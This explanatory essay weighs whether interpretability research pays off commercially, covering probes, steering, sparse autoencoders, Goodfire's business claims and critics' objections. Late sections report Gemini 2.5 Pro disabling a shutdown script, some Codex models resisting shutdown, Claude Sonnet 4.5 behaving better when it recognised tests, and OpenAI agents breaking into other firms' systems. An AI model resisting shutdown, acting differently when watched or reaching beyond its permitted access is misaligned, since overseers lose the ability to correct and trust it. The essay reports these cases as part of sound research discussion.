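# Interpretability as a tool for debugging and improving AI models: the claims and the evidence

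## What interpretability is, and what it would mean for it to pay for itself

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Most of it now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers write the procedure that trains these models, but not the rules a trained model follows when it answers a question or refuses a request. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an "interpretability gap", meaning that people can observe what a model does far better than they can explain how it does it. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer the computations a network has learned. This is usually compared to working out a computer program from its compiled code, a comparison that *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and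 Kwaśnicka, 2025) credits to the researcher Chris Olah.

Researchers have mostly justified interpretability on grounds of safety or scientific curiosity. Some companies now also argue that the research earns back what it costs, because a developer who understands a model can debug it, steer it, train it better and run it more cheaply. Judging that argument requires defining some terms and deciding what counts as earning back the cost.

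### From text to activations

A language model computes with numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers.

Each layer performs two operations. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. In "Paris is the capital of", the vector at "of" is little use for predicting the next word until attention has brought in something from "Paris" and "capital". The second, a block called the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately, and often does the work of retrieving facts. Both operations add their output to the vector that came in:

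new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. They change with the input, whereas the weights, the parameters that determine the computation, stay fixed once training ends. As Barez and colleagues explain, the activation vector at any layer equals the starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added to it, so researchers can ask how much each component contributed.

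The weights come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Knowing grammar, facts and programming helps with prediction, so the model learns much of each. The pretrained model can continue text but is not yet an assistant. Post-training then shapes the model's behavior using examples of good answers, preferences between competing answers, or rewards for results such as code that passes its tests.

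Neither stage produces a description of what the model has learned. The blog Astral Codex Ten uses the common description of models as "grown, not built". A badly chosen reward can teach a model a bad habit, and ordinary testing will expose the habit only if somebody thinks to test for it.

### Features, dictionaries and circuits

Early researchers hoped to find one neuron per concept, but they found that many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. In a toy example from Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 active together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread", so no neuron means anything on its own.

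Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to concepts. A feature is often a direction in activation space (the space in which each number in the vector is one coordinate). Barez and colleagues require that a feature's strength predict the presence of the concept, and that raising or lowering it change the model's behaviour accordingly. The leading explanation for why single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. The survey treats this as a hypothesis.

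A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for separating such features. It is a second network trained to rebuild activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total strength of the features used. Suppose the dictionary holds three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild it from 0.6 of the first direction and 0.8 of the second, a total strength of 1.4, or from 1.0 of the third alone. Both are exact, but the single feature has the lower penalty because its total strength is lower. The method has recovered millions of features from real models. A person or another model must then work out what each feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it, and Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be illusory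 or have no causal role. A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, uses no dictionary. It pairs one model that turns an activation into text with another that rebuilds the activation from that text.

While features are what a model represents, a circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a particular computation. The standard example is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads (the parallel units within an attention operation). One head records, at each position, which token came just before. The other finds an earlier position where the preceding token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position. If "Dr Okafor" has appeared once in a document, this circuit makes "Okafor" more likely after the next "Dr".

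### Probing and steering, with numbers

Suppose that a model's activation at some layer held only two numbers instead of several thousand, and that an engineer wants to know whether the text so far is a complaint. She collects activations from texts that people have labelled and fits a probe, a small classifier trained to read a concept from a model's activations. The fit gives weights (2, −1) and a bias of −0.5. For a new text the activation is (1.0, 0.4), so

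score = (2 × 1.0) − (1 × 0.4) − 0.5 = 1.1

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−score), turns this score into a probability of about 0.75 that the text is a complaint. This method is called probing, and it does not change the model.

Next she subtracts (1, −0.5), half the weight vector, from the activation and lets the remaining layers run on the result. The activation is now (0, 0.9), the score is −1.4 and the probability is about 0.20. Changing a model's behaviour by adding or removing a feature in its activations as it runs is called steering. The model's weights don't change, and the behaviour reverts when she stops steering.

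Subtracting a probe's weights must lower that probe's score, so the fall from 0.75 to 0.20 follows from arithmetic alone. Only the model's outputs can show whether it now writes as though the text were not a complaint. Engineers do reuse probe weights in this way, and *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) lists the practice beside the main alternative, steering along the difference between the average activations of the two groups. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions between those two kinds in three language models, holding the disturbance to unrelated text constant. In every model, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that detected the concept best was not the one that steered it best. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference of averages.

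The toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose complaints and other texts differ on average only in the first number, by 1, and the second number contains the same noise as the first, plus some more. A good probe will subtract the second number to cancel the shared noise. (If the variances within each group are 1 and 2 and the covariance is 1, the best linear separator is (2, −1).) But the groups differ along (1, 0), so steering along the probe's weights also changes the second number, which has the same average in both groups. A tool that reads a model well may therefore be a poor tool for repairing it, and evidence that it works for one use is not evidence that it works for the other.

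### Five ways to pay, and the test for each

Understanding a model could pay in five ways, and each has rivals that need no look inside.

| Way of paying | What a developer would do | Rivals that work from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Use internal evidence to locate the cause of a failure, or to discover one that testing missed | More test prompts; a second model that reviews the outputs |
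| Steering | Change a behaviour while the model runs, without retraining | A better prompt; fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) |
| Better training | Use internal signals to choose training data or correct rewards | Filtering the data by its text; redesigning the reward |
| Cheaper or better architectures | Redesign or remove parts of the network, knowing what they do | Trial and error; standard compression methods |
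| Products | Sell monitors, explanations or scientific findings drawn from a model | Ordinary classifiers; conventional data analysis |

The benefits of interpretability arrive at different times. A steering fix can improve a model within the week, while an insight about architecture helps only when somebody uses it to build another model.

The rivals in the right-hand column are what researchers call baselines. A baseline is the simplest competing method for the same task, and the gain from interpretability counts only so far as it exceeds what the best baseline gives, less the cost of the tools and labour:

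net gain = (benefit with interpretability − benefit with the best baseline) − extra cost of tools and labour

In a hypothetical example, a company's support bot misquotes refund terms, and an audit of the bot's internals finds faults worth $120,000 a year to fix. A second model that reads the transcripts would have found faults worth $100,000, so the audit contributed only $20,000. If the audit's engineers and computing cost $50,000 more than the second model, the company is $30,000 worse off than if it had used the second model instead. A probe that reads the bot's activations may be better value than the second model even if it catches slightly fewer faults, because the bot computes those activations anyway and the probe adds only a few multiplications.

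Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose much the same standard, which they describe as "marginal leverage" over simpler methods that require no deep understanding of mechanisms. They complain that researchers too often compare interpretability methods only with one another. Such comparisons can mislead because some simple methods also look inside the model. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to try the simplest methods first and add complexity only if those fail, and it counts probing and steering as simple methods, along with prompting. So when a probe beats a sparse autoencoder, one interpretability method has beaten a more complex one. Whether it was worth looking inside the model at all depends on how the probe compares with a prompt or a second model.

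The test is deliberately hard for basic research to pass. Orgad and colleagues accept computer scientist David Bau's argument that nobody can yet predict which techniques will turn out to be useful, and they do not require every project to produce practical benefits immediately. This uncertainty is a good reason to fund basic research, but it is not evidence that the research has already produced those benefits.

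### Grades of evidence

Evidence that interpretability has helped comes in three grades, and company announcements and research papers often run them together.

The weakest is an explanation given after the fact. A team notices that its model flatters users, retrains it on better examples, and afterwards finds a feature that tracks flattery. The feature may be real, but the retraining fixed the problem. Such explanations also tend to be partial. Barez and colleagues note that an analysis can find one genuine causal pathway and miss others, and that even a well-verified mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) catalogues cases in which findings imply broader claims than the evidence supports.

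A controlled research comparison, which tests an interpretability method and a serious baseline on the same task and reports both results, is better. For example, Sadeghi and Becker test whether a model's activations reveal that it can answer correctly. They compare their probe with the model's uncertainty over the first token of its answer, which requires only the output probabilities. The usual weakness of such studies is that they differ from practice, since many use small models and artificial tasks.

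The third grade of evidence is use in a deployed model. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used a probe to estimate how often its Mythos model registered that it was in a test, and Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate of 8 to 17% of the time. A developer that spends effort on a method for a model it plans to sell presumably finds the method useful, and the method can at least be applied to a full-sized system. But a company can adopt a tool when one that takes less effort would have worked as well, and outsiders will rarely hear about it. The most persuasive evidence would be a method that was used in a deployed model and also beat its baseline there.

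### What "improving capability" means

Claims that interpretability makes models more capable can mean three things. The model may score higher on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. It may do more reliably what it could already do, with fewer made-up facts and mistakes. Or it may do the same work for less money. Most claims for interpretability concern reliability and cost, though "more capable" suggests higher scores to most readers.

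An experiment by Sadeghi and Becker shows that a change to a model may be useful even if it barely affects accuracy. They steered three models toward "unknown" on a set of factual questions. Where a model's wrong answers had varied across repeated attempts, steering raised the share of abstentions by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with only 2 to 5 points where the model had consistently repeated the same wrong answer. Steering seldom turned a wrong answer into a right one, even where the model had produced the right one on another attempt, so a benchmark that counts correct answers would show almost no improvement. A hospital or a law firm might still prefer the steered model, provided that it did not also abstain too often on questions it would have answered correctly. The value of the change depends on how much worse a wrong answer is for the user than no answer.

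## The case that understanding models will pay for itself

The fullest commercial case for interpretability comes from Goodfire, a San Francisco startup that does interpretability research and sells tools based on it. Its founders argue that developers cannot see what they are changing when they train a model, so they waste effort and struggle to trace faults afterwards. Since 2024, the company has changed its account of what customers would pay for.

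### From repairing models to shaping them

Goodfire raised $7 million in August 2024 to build a tool for debugging and editing AI models. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, promised developers a view of a model's internal processes and precise control over its output, which she compared to brain surgery. The tool was meant to reduce retraining and trial-and-error prompt writing. In an early example, *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, the company trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of Llama 3 8B, which Meta had already finished training. It labelled the features automatically and changed the model's answers by strengthening or weakening individual features.

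In April 2025 Goodfire raised another $50 million from investors including Anthropic. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* presented Ember, a platform meant to give customers programmable access to the internals of any model. The company now promised that customers would improve a model's performance and discover knowledge hidden inside it, as well as shape its behaviour.

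Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, compares debugging a model to debugging ordinary software in the company's *On Optimism for Interpretability*. When ordinary software crashes, the programmer gets a stack trace, a record of the function calls that led to the crash. A developer whose language model misbehaves has no such record and usually retrains the model on different data. Ho wants tools that trace a bad answer back to parts of the model and to the training data behind it. He also wants "model diffing", which would show what a round of training had changed, much as programmers compare two versions of a file.

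Ho's main example is the April 2025 ChatGPT update that made the chatbot flatter its users excessively. OpenAI released the update even though its expert testers had said the model felt "off". Ho thinks good tools for examining the model's internals might have let OpenAI turn this vague complaint into a specific finding. That is plausible but untested. People also noticed the flattery without looking inside the model, so the tools would only have helped diagnose it.

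Ho gives reasons to expect such tools. Researchers can read every weight and activation and repeat an experiment as often as they like, which biologists cannot do with a cell. Language models can do much of the labelling. Few people have tried, and he guessed that fewer than 150 researchers worldwide worked on interpretability full time.

By February 2026 Goodfire was also selling control over training. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced $150 million in new funding at a $1.25 billion valuation and described the product as a "model design environment". The product's two main uses are designing models intentionally and extracting scientific knowledge from them. Goodfire supported the first with its own report that it had halved a language model's hallucinations, and the second with a finding about markers of Alzheimer's disease.

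OpenAI has since shown interest as a customer, agreeing in November 2026 to let Goodfire's researchers analyse its models during training runs for debugging and alignment. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported the same month that OpenAI had also considered buying the company. The two sides reached no deal. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of that story, this was because Goodfire's managers thought staying independent and selling to several developers might be worth more in the long run.

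A developer's interest in using these tools on its own models is better evidence of their commercial value than a venture investor's hope of reselling shares. But OpenAI might have signed the agreement even if it expected no commercial return. It was under political pressure after its agents had broken into other companies' systems, and it presented the agreement partly as a way to meet safety commitments.

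### Intentional design, step by step

Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, made the argument about training in Goodfire's February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers now train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data or the rewards in ways they hope will help, and train again, which McGrath calls guess-and-check. He grants that scaling laws, which predict how a model's average error falls as it grows, give developers some foresight, but they don't predict which habits the model will pick up. He wants to turn training from an open-loop system, like a heater on a timer, into a closed-loop one, like a heater with a thermostat.

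The next step in the argument is that training feedback carries little information. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards, a whole answer usually receives a single number, and a label recording which of two answers a person preferred carries at most one bit. Suppose an expert reads a model's solution to a physics problem and sees that the method is right but the units are wrong. A score of 0.4 leaves out nearly everything she knows about the solution. It also doesn't identify which part of the model caused the error, so training spreads the correction thinly over everything that contributed to the answer.

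Interpretability is supposed to let researchers connect the expert's comments to parts of the model. If they know that a direction in the activations corresponds to a concept, they can match a comment about that concept to the direction, and strengthen or weaken what the model learns along that direction. McGrath expects most of the early benefit in post-training, because pretraining has already formed the concepts that the tools need to find.

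His worked example is a text in which the model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's maths and also teaches it to talk like a pirate all the time. Training works through gradients, lists of numbers that show which way to push each part of the model to reduce its error. McGrath splits the gradient up using the features of a sparse autoencoder:

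effect on a feature = average over tokens of (strength of the feature × overlap between its direction and the gradient)

The overlap here is the inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. In an invented example with two tokens, a maths feature has direction (1, 0) and a pirate feature has direction (0, 1). A positive number means that training will strengthen the feature.

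| | Gradient | Maths: strength × overlap | Pirate: strength × overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | (0.2, 0.6) | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Second token | (0.8, 0.2) | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Average | | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Training on this text would teach the model piracy almost as strongly as arithmetic. When McGrath did the calculation on a real model, he found that the text also strengthened features for encouraging language and for transitions that begin with "So", though nobody had requested either.

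A developer who sees this list could choose to have the model learn the maths but not the pirate speech. McGrath warns that simply deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails. The training text still rewards pirate speech, so the model learns to produce it another way. He writes that other algorithms do allow the choice, and that the key is to avoid working against the training signal. A developer could even use pirate texts to train the model not to talk like a pirate.

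McGrath admits that ordinary methods could solve this toy problem. A developer could generate maths solutions in plain English, or train on pairs of pirate and plain answers with the plain one marked as better. He claims that his approach needs no extra data and allows a separate choice for every training example. He imagines a language model using a written set of principles to decide what the other model should learn from each example. This would matter most where developers cannot predict what unwanted behaviour the data will teach, and McGrath cites experiments in which narrow training data had large and unexpected effects on a model's general behaviour. His essay does not test the pirate method against the ordinary ones.

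Many machine learning researchers will object that this has been tried before. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" is that methods that build in human knowledge tend to lose, over time, to general methods that use more computing power. McGrath answers that training still finds the solution, and that he doesn't want to write human rules into the network. The interpretability tools use additional computation to select what the model learns from each example. He expects developers to get more from each unit of computing without scaling up less.

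This is a fair answer, but whether it succeeds depends on the tools. If the list of features leaves out whatever doesn't fit a human label, choosing from it reintroduces human preconceptions. McGrath himself concedes that features may change their meaning during training, that long chains of actions are hard to interpret, and that present techniques can shape only fairly simple behaviours.

The essay's last argument is that intentional design would give interpretability its first measure of progress that anyone outside the field cares about. Researchers could check whether their tools made training produce the result they wanted. Better tools should produce better models, and a field with a score to improve usually improves it. The score would have to be compared with a baseline, though, because a team could choose tasks on which careful data filtering would have worked equally well.

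### Selling explanations

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different commercial reason in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He argued that interpretability could give a company an advantage in industries that especially value explanations for decisions. Ho refers to the same market when he mentions medical diagnosis and finance.

A lender that must give rejected applicants a reason could ask a language model to explain its own decision. This costs almost nothing, but the explanation may be plausible and still have little connection to the computation that produced the rejection. If the lender could trace the decision to the applicant's debts and show that her postcode played no part, it could use a language model where it currently can't. Opening a new market in this way may be worth far more than a small improvement in quality.

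The obvious alternative is a simple scoring formula, which anyone can already explain. The argument therefore holds only if the language model decides better than the formula, the internal explanation is accurate, and regulators accept it. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the argument, because Anthropic sells models to such industries and, according to IT之家, invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

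Some academics want the whole field to aim at practical results. Orgad and colleagues ask that interpretability beat simpler methods, and they judge how "actionable" a finding is by its concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how specific an action the finding supports, and validation is the evidence that the action works. "This model has a flattery feature" is not very concrete. "Remove these 400 training examples, because they strengthen the flattery feature" is concrete, but it remains unvalidated until somebody removes them, retrains the model and finds less flattery. McGrath's pirate example is concrete by these measures but not yet validated.

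### Are networks easier to read than anyone thought?

All of these plans require working out what the parts of a model represent, and until recently most researchers thought single neurons were almost impossible to interpret. Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, challenged this view on 15 October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that most neurons have one main meaning and that the field, himself included, had misread the evidence for superposition. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

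His best-known case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014. It responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and researchers had long cited it as proof that networks pack unrelated things into a single neuron. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. According to the Hindustan Times, it also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

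He describes a process in language models that he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect, during training, new patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the finished neuron might take it for an arbitrary mixture.

A retraining experiment supports the argument more strongly than reinterpreted examples could. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks stored unrelated concepts together when they had too few neurons, the small versions should have done so the most. He reports that their neurons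 instead covered broader concepts, so that one car neuron replaced many neurons for particular kinds of car.

The figures for language models have attracted the most attention, and they are easy to misuse:

| Model | Date | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | Neurons that an automated method could explain, by its most generous measure | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
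| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job, often with small related offshoots | Roughly 90% |

A pole is one side of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. A neuron that does one job when positive and another when negative can therefore count as two clean poles. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, about another 7% of poles had two related jobs, and Cammarata's team did not yet understand 2 to 4%.

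The figures of 1.7% and 90% don't show how much the readable share of a language model has grown, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his blog, thezvi, though he thinks the work valuable. They come from different models, count different units and answer different questions. In the 2023 project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, a model used the description to predict when the neuron would fire, and the score depended on how well the predictions matched the neuron's actual activity. A neuron could have one main meaning and still fail that test because the description was clumsy or the neuron also fired weakly at other things.

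The two GPT-2 XL results at least concern the same model, but the tools and the standard changed between them. With 500 neurons drawn at random, chance would shift the 70% by only about 4 percentage points either way, but the judgement about what counts as one meaning could shift it much further. Cammarata says his percentages depend on how many of a neuron's weak activations one counts, and he wants readers to treat them as a rough indication.

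Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look like mixtures, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, which also quotes him as calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". With a loose definition, a clever observer can find a theme in almost anything. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, unintentionally illustrates this in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He invents a neuron that fires for sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and suggests that the common thread might be things manufactured in Italy. That label may be right, and the way to test it is to use it to predict how the neuron will respond to examples that nobody looked at when choosing it.

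Nanda's other doubt would remain even if every label were right. According to the Hindustan Times, he worries that nobody could guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something dangerous when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs, not counting larger groups. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because researchers could know what most neurons respond to without knowing what those neurons do in combination.

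Cammarata already favored Goodfire before he joined, and Deng's 2024 announcement quotes him praising the team. His essay also matters commercially. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in it during the talks with Goodfire.

### Why easier reading would lower every price

If Cammarata is even mostly right, interpretability becomes cheaper. Researchers have to train a sparse autoencoder for each model, and often for each layer, and it never reconstructs the activations perfectly. Reading the neurons directly would avoid both the training cost and the reconstruction error. Researchers would still have to label the neurons, but AI agents could do most of the labelling.

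One set of neuron labels would also serve every use. An engineer could look up which neurons were active during a bad answer, turn some of them down, or check which ones a new batch of training data would strengthen. A model designer could look for redundant neurons, and a company could sell a tool that monitors the labeled neurons. Today each of these projects may have to pay for its own tools.

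For the company whose support bot misquoted refund terms, the internal audit's extra cost of $50,000 turned a $20,000 gain into a $30,000 loss. If direct reading cut that cost to $5,000, the audit would leave the company $15,000 better off.

Cammarata also argues that bigger networks have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, and that each neuron researchers understand helps them to understand its neighbours. If so, each neuron would take less effort to understand as models grow, whereas most people have assumed it would take more.

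But a lower price does not increase the benefit. In the refund example, if the second model had found every fault the audit found, the audit would not have been worth even $5,000.

### What should happen if the case is right

The proponents' argument commits them to predictions that other people can check.

- Teams with access to a model's internals should find faults, or the causes of faults, that teams with the same budget and only the outputs miss. Explaining a fault that users have already reported is weaker support.
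- Turning features or neurons up and down should change a chosen behaviour with less damage to everything else than a good prompt or a short round of fine-tuning does.
- Choosing what a model learns from each example should beat filtering or rewriting the data, at equal cost. The advantage should last through long training runs and grow, or at least hold, in larger models. If it shrinks as models grow, the Bitter Lesson has won after all.
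- Better interpretability tools should lead to better trained models. If researchers keep producing more accurate feature dictionaries and the models trained with them don't improve, McGrath's measure of progress isn't working.
- Knowledge of what parts of a network do should let engineers build or compress models more cheaply than trial and error does.
- Hospitals, banks and similar customers should pay extra for models whose decisions a developer can trace, and the explanations should still hold when somebody deliberately changes the facts they cite.
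- People outside Goodfire, given only the label of a neuron, should be able to predict when it fires on new text, including when it fires weakly. They should do this about as well for the largest models as for small ones, and at a lower cost per neuron.

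## The objections: too little benefit, or benefit at too high a risk

Some critics of the commercial case think interpretability has produced little that an engineer would pay for, and doubt that it will. Others think it may well work, but fear that it will speed up the development of dangerous systems or ruin a safety check that developers will need later.

### Few tools that engineers choose

In February 2023, Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, began *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of blog posts in which he judges interpretations by how useful they are. By then a database listed more than 5,000 papers on the subject, but engineers working on real systems seldom used interpretability tools.

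Casper blamed the way researchers check their work. Typically, a researcher looks at the images or texts that activate a neuron, thinks of a description that fits, and publishes this hypothesis as a finding. To sample the field fairly, Casper took all four papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, with "interpretability" in their titles. He thought none tested its method in a way that would convince an engineer. He wanted researchers to use an interpretation to predict how a model will handle unusual inputs, to guide an edit that changes what the model does, or to replace the model with a simpler program.

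Casper also helped to build such a test, a benchmark for whether interpretability tools can find "Trojan horses" in neural networks (Filan 2023, an interview with him for the podcast AXRP). A trojan is a planted fault, such as an image classifier that gives a wrong answer whenever a certain small patch appears in the picture. Ordinary test data won't reveal the fault, because the patch isn't in it. Casper and his colleagues planted 12 trojans and ran nine tools that generate images meant to show what a network responds to. People then tried to identify each trigger from the images in a multiple-choice test. Even with the better tools, they succeeded less than half the time on average. Casper knew of no other tools that suited the task, since most interpretability methods analyse examples that somebody has already collected. Such methods can help to explain a known fault but are poor at finding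 a new one.

Casper also complained that mechanistic interpretability researchers mostly studied tasks so simple that a person could guess the mechanism, and nobody needs a neural network for a task if they can write down the mechanism themselves. He also warned that large networks contain so many possible circuits that a determined researcher can find one for almost anything. Other researchers had shown that they could get a network to do a task just by deleting the connections that didn't help. So isolating a circuit that performs a task doesn't prove that the whole model performs the task that way.

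Much of this evidence is now old and concerns image classifiers and small language models. Casper later accepted that at least one piece of work had narrowly met his standard of beating other methods at something useful. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that the field's record was already better than its reputation, and cites several model designs that drew on interpretability findings. But Casper's main demand doesn't depend on the age of the evidence. He asks people to judge an interpretability tool by the same standard as any other tool, and to give it no credit for being difficult or interesting.

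### Can anyone summarise a system this complex?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an AI Frontiers essay, that better testing would not be enough. They think that reverse-engineering a large network is probably the wrong goal. Scientists who study complex systems rarely start from the smallest parts. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up each neuron's contribution.

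They argue mainly that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind can't capture what an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which makes it roughly a billion times smaller. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably throw most of the model away.

Hendrycks and Hiscott object to summaries that keep the common patterns and leave out the exceptions, because the exceptions are what matter. People use large networks because no short list of rules handles the odd cases, and those cases are often where a system does something dangerous. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues more generally that an AI agent interacting with its surroundings may be computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict its behaviour faster than by running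 it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also list methods that disappointed researchers after early excitement:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classification. In 2020 researchers found that some of these maps barely changed when they set layers of the network to random values, so the maps could hardly have been showing what the network had learned.
- In 2021 researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one clear pattern. When they used a different set of sentences, the pattern disappeared and the neuron responded most to something else.
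- In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, used for one task. The components did worse at explaining the model's answers once the team slightly changed the format of the task.

The argument about size is a strong objection to promises of a complete and readable account of a model, but a weaker one to attempts to explain a single behaviour. Such an explanation can be much shorter than an account of the whole model, just as the record of a software crash is far shorter than the program that crashed. A support bot might misquote refund terms because of a single mistaken association, and an engineer could find and fix that without understanding the rest of the bot. But she couldn't rule out another part of the model producing the same mistake under different conditions. This uncertainty is a serious problem for someone who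 wants a guarantee of safety, but matters much less to a company that wants fewer refund errors.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still support looking inside models. They recommend representation engineering, which finds meaningful patterns across many neurons at once and strengthens or suppresses them. Hendrycks helped develop the method, and he reports using it to make models more honest and harder to attack. Like Goodfire's tools, it needs access to a model's activations. If it works as well as he thinks, it supports the claim that interpretability is useful, but it would leave little reason to fund a map of every neuron and circuit.

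### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

The most damaging doubts came from inside the field. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already stopped hoping for full understanding by July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He thought that detecting 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, would be a real help if developers combined it with other methods.

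The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a major reason for the change. It spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how accurately a dictionary of a given sparsity could reconstruct a model's activations. The accuracy improved, but nobody could say what the improvement was good for. The team learned more by testing the dictionaries on specific tasks. It had predicted, for example, that probes built from a few dictionary features would work better on unfamiliar text, but this was mostly false. It still considers the dictionaries useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

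Other obstacles made full understanding seem far off. Larger dictionaries kept finding concepts that smaller ones had missed, and the remaining error showed no sign of going away. When researchers disabled one component to see what it did, other components compensated, which made the results hard to interpret. Newer models also reason at length and use outside tools, and most existing methods work poorly for both.

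The team now chooses a practical goal and then a "proxy task" that measures progress towards it on today's models. It tries the simplest methods first. One such method proved useful when the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The researchers had the model solve maths problems in a computer terminal, and told it that it would shut down if it asked for the next problem. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when they had explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. When the researchers read its written reasoning, they saw that it was confused about whether to finish the maths or obey the shutdown, although its behaviour had looked like an instinct for self-preservation. They added an instruction that shutdown came first, and from then on the model always complied.

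So the team found an alarming fault, diagnosed it and fixed it without examining any activations. Goodfire's argument depends on there being many faults that developers can't handle this way. One example doesn't show how common such faults are, and the fix may not work on other models. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

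The team also describes a case where examining the model did help. Anthropic's usual alignment tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction that represented awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The obvious alternative, writing more realistic tests, is hard when the model can spot text written by another model. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the work that had gone into them. Nanda opened his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with case studies that he said had strongly influenced his thinking.

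On this evidence, a developer may be wise to hire people who can work with activations, but it has much less reason to pay for a detailed explanation of the whole model.

### Whether short-term tests starve basic science

Many researchers think that the pragmatic approach will prevent the discoveries that would matter most. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had developed them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Someone had similarly replied to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an earlier post sceptical about the usefulness of several celebrated findings, that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what electricity was.

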